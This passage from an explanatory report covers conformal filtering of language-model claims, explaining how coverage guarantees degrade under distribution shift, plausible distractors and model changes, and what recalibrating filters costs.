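Their theorem guarantees 90% coverage minus a penalty that depends on how much the conformity scores differ between the old and new subjects. Without labels from the new subject, a designer cannot measure that penalty or tell users how much coverage remains.

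A claim filter could use the same weights, although Lin and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. Their classifier uses only the wording of the question. If users of a biography service began asking about less famous people, the prompts would look almost the same, so the weights would barely change.

### Plausible falsehoods

Reweighting also cannot help if a model starts making new kinds of mistakes on the same questions. Chen and colleagues simulated this in systems that give the model a reference document along with the question. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in test answers with *distractors*, which are plausible false claims. They generated the distractors with gpt-5-nano and kept only those that a model classified as claims it might have produced itself.

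Coverage fell sharply as the share of distractors rose, and on mathematics problems it dropped quickly even at 10%. Chen and colleagues plot the results without printing the values, but a simple calculation shows why the fall can be so steep. In an answer with 20 true claims, replacing 10% of them adds two distractors. If the filter keeps 30% of true claims and distractors score just as well, it removes both distractors only 0.7² = 49% of the time, so 90% coverage falls to about 44%. With five distractors, it falls to about 15%.

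The researchers then also added distractors to the calibration answers. When the share matched the 25% in the test answers, coverage returned to the target, but many more answers were empty. When the share was only 10%, coverage stayed well below the target. A designer would not know the right share in advance.

Few systems would face so many convincing falsehoods at once, but a single group of questions might. A model could confuse a new drug with an older one and get many details wrong in a consistent way. If questions about that drug made up 5% of the total and their coverage fell from 90% to 44%, overall coverage would still be about 88%.

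### Gaps in newer models

The claim-filter experiments that report coverage by group used answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, small open models or the 2023 systems in ExpertQA. Newer models get more facts right, but there is little evidence on whether the gaps between groups have narrowed.

Chen and colleagues asked two larger 2025 models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write biographies of little-known people from a set of 198. They measured how often a biography contained enough correct information, judged against the person's Wikipedia page. Both models did better when given that page, so they apparently still lacked some of the facts. When all the models had the page, Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model, did about as well as the larger two. For obscure people, a good source may therefore matter more than a larger model.

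A biography scores higher on this measure for including information, so the score does not show how many false claims the models made. Measuring a gap would also require the same test of these two models on famous people, which Chen and colleagues did not report.

The size of the gaps in current models is unknown. Rehman and Yeh did not divide their GPT-6 Luna results by group, and GPT-5's score on speech-language pathology exam questions is weak evidence about long answers with many claims.

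Better models could make a gap easier to miss. Suppose that, before filtering, a new model's answers contain no false claims for 95% of well-known people and 70% of obscure people. If 70% of questions are about well-known people, overall coverage is already 87.5%, so a global-threshold filter with an 80% target would delete no claims. Coverage for obscure people would stay ten points below the target. A separate threshold for obscure people would still correct this.

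### When to recalibrate

A threshold applies only to the models that produced the calibration data. Depending on the scorer, a score may be the share of repeated answers that support a claim, or a number the model gave when asked how sure it was. In the amoxicillin example, a threshold of 0.81 removed the false claim about flu, which scored 0.60. Another scorer might rank the four claims in the same order but give them higher scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.84 and 0.82, so the old threshold would keep all four, including the false one.

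Changing the model that writes the answers can also lower coverage, even if the new model is more accurate. Suppose the old model made five false claims per answer, each with a 4% chance of passing the filter. If these chances are independent, coverage is 0.96⁵, or 82%. A new model might make only two false claims but repeat them so consistently that each has a 15% chance of passing. Coverage would then be 0.85², or 72%.

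To test calibration on another model's answers, Chen and colleagues calibrated filters for three small open models on GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then repeated the test with 50 answers from the small model itself. With the GPT-4 data, coverage often fell below the target, especially when the target was strict. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods that check whether the reference document supports a claim maintained coverage with Qwen3-4B, but kept far fewer true claims and did worse with Llama-3.2-3B.

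The change of model may not explain the whole drop. People labelled the GPT-4 claims and gpt-5-nano labelled the test claims, so the labelling standard changed too. With only 50 calibration answers and a 90% target, coverage would also typically vary by about four points by chance. Chen and colleagues still conclude that calibration data must come from the same answering and scoring models that people will use.

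The cost of recalibrating depends on what has changed. If only the scorer changes, the designer can rescore the old claims and keep their labels. A new answering model produces new claims, which all need labels. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, labelling 500 biographies in each of three groups would cost $6,000 every time the answering model changed. Labelling with a language model would be cheaper, but it would again risk less accurate labels for some groups.

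A commercial provider may also change a model without telling its users. Noh and colleagues chose open models for scoring partly to avoid this. A designer who relies on a commercial model can keep checking a small sample of recent answers in each group. If the target is 80%, checking 100 answers per group would usually reveal a drop to 65%, as happened in Noh and colleagues' test, because the measured rate typically varies by only about four points by chance.
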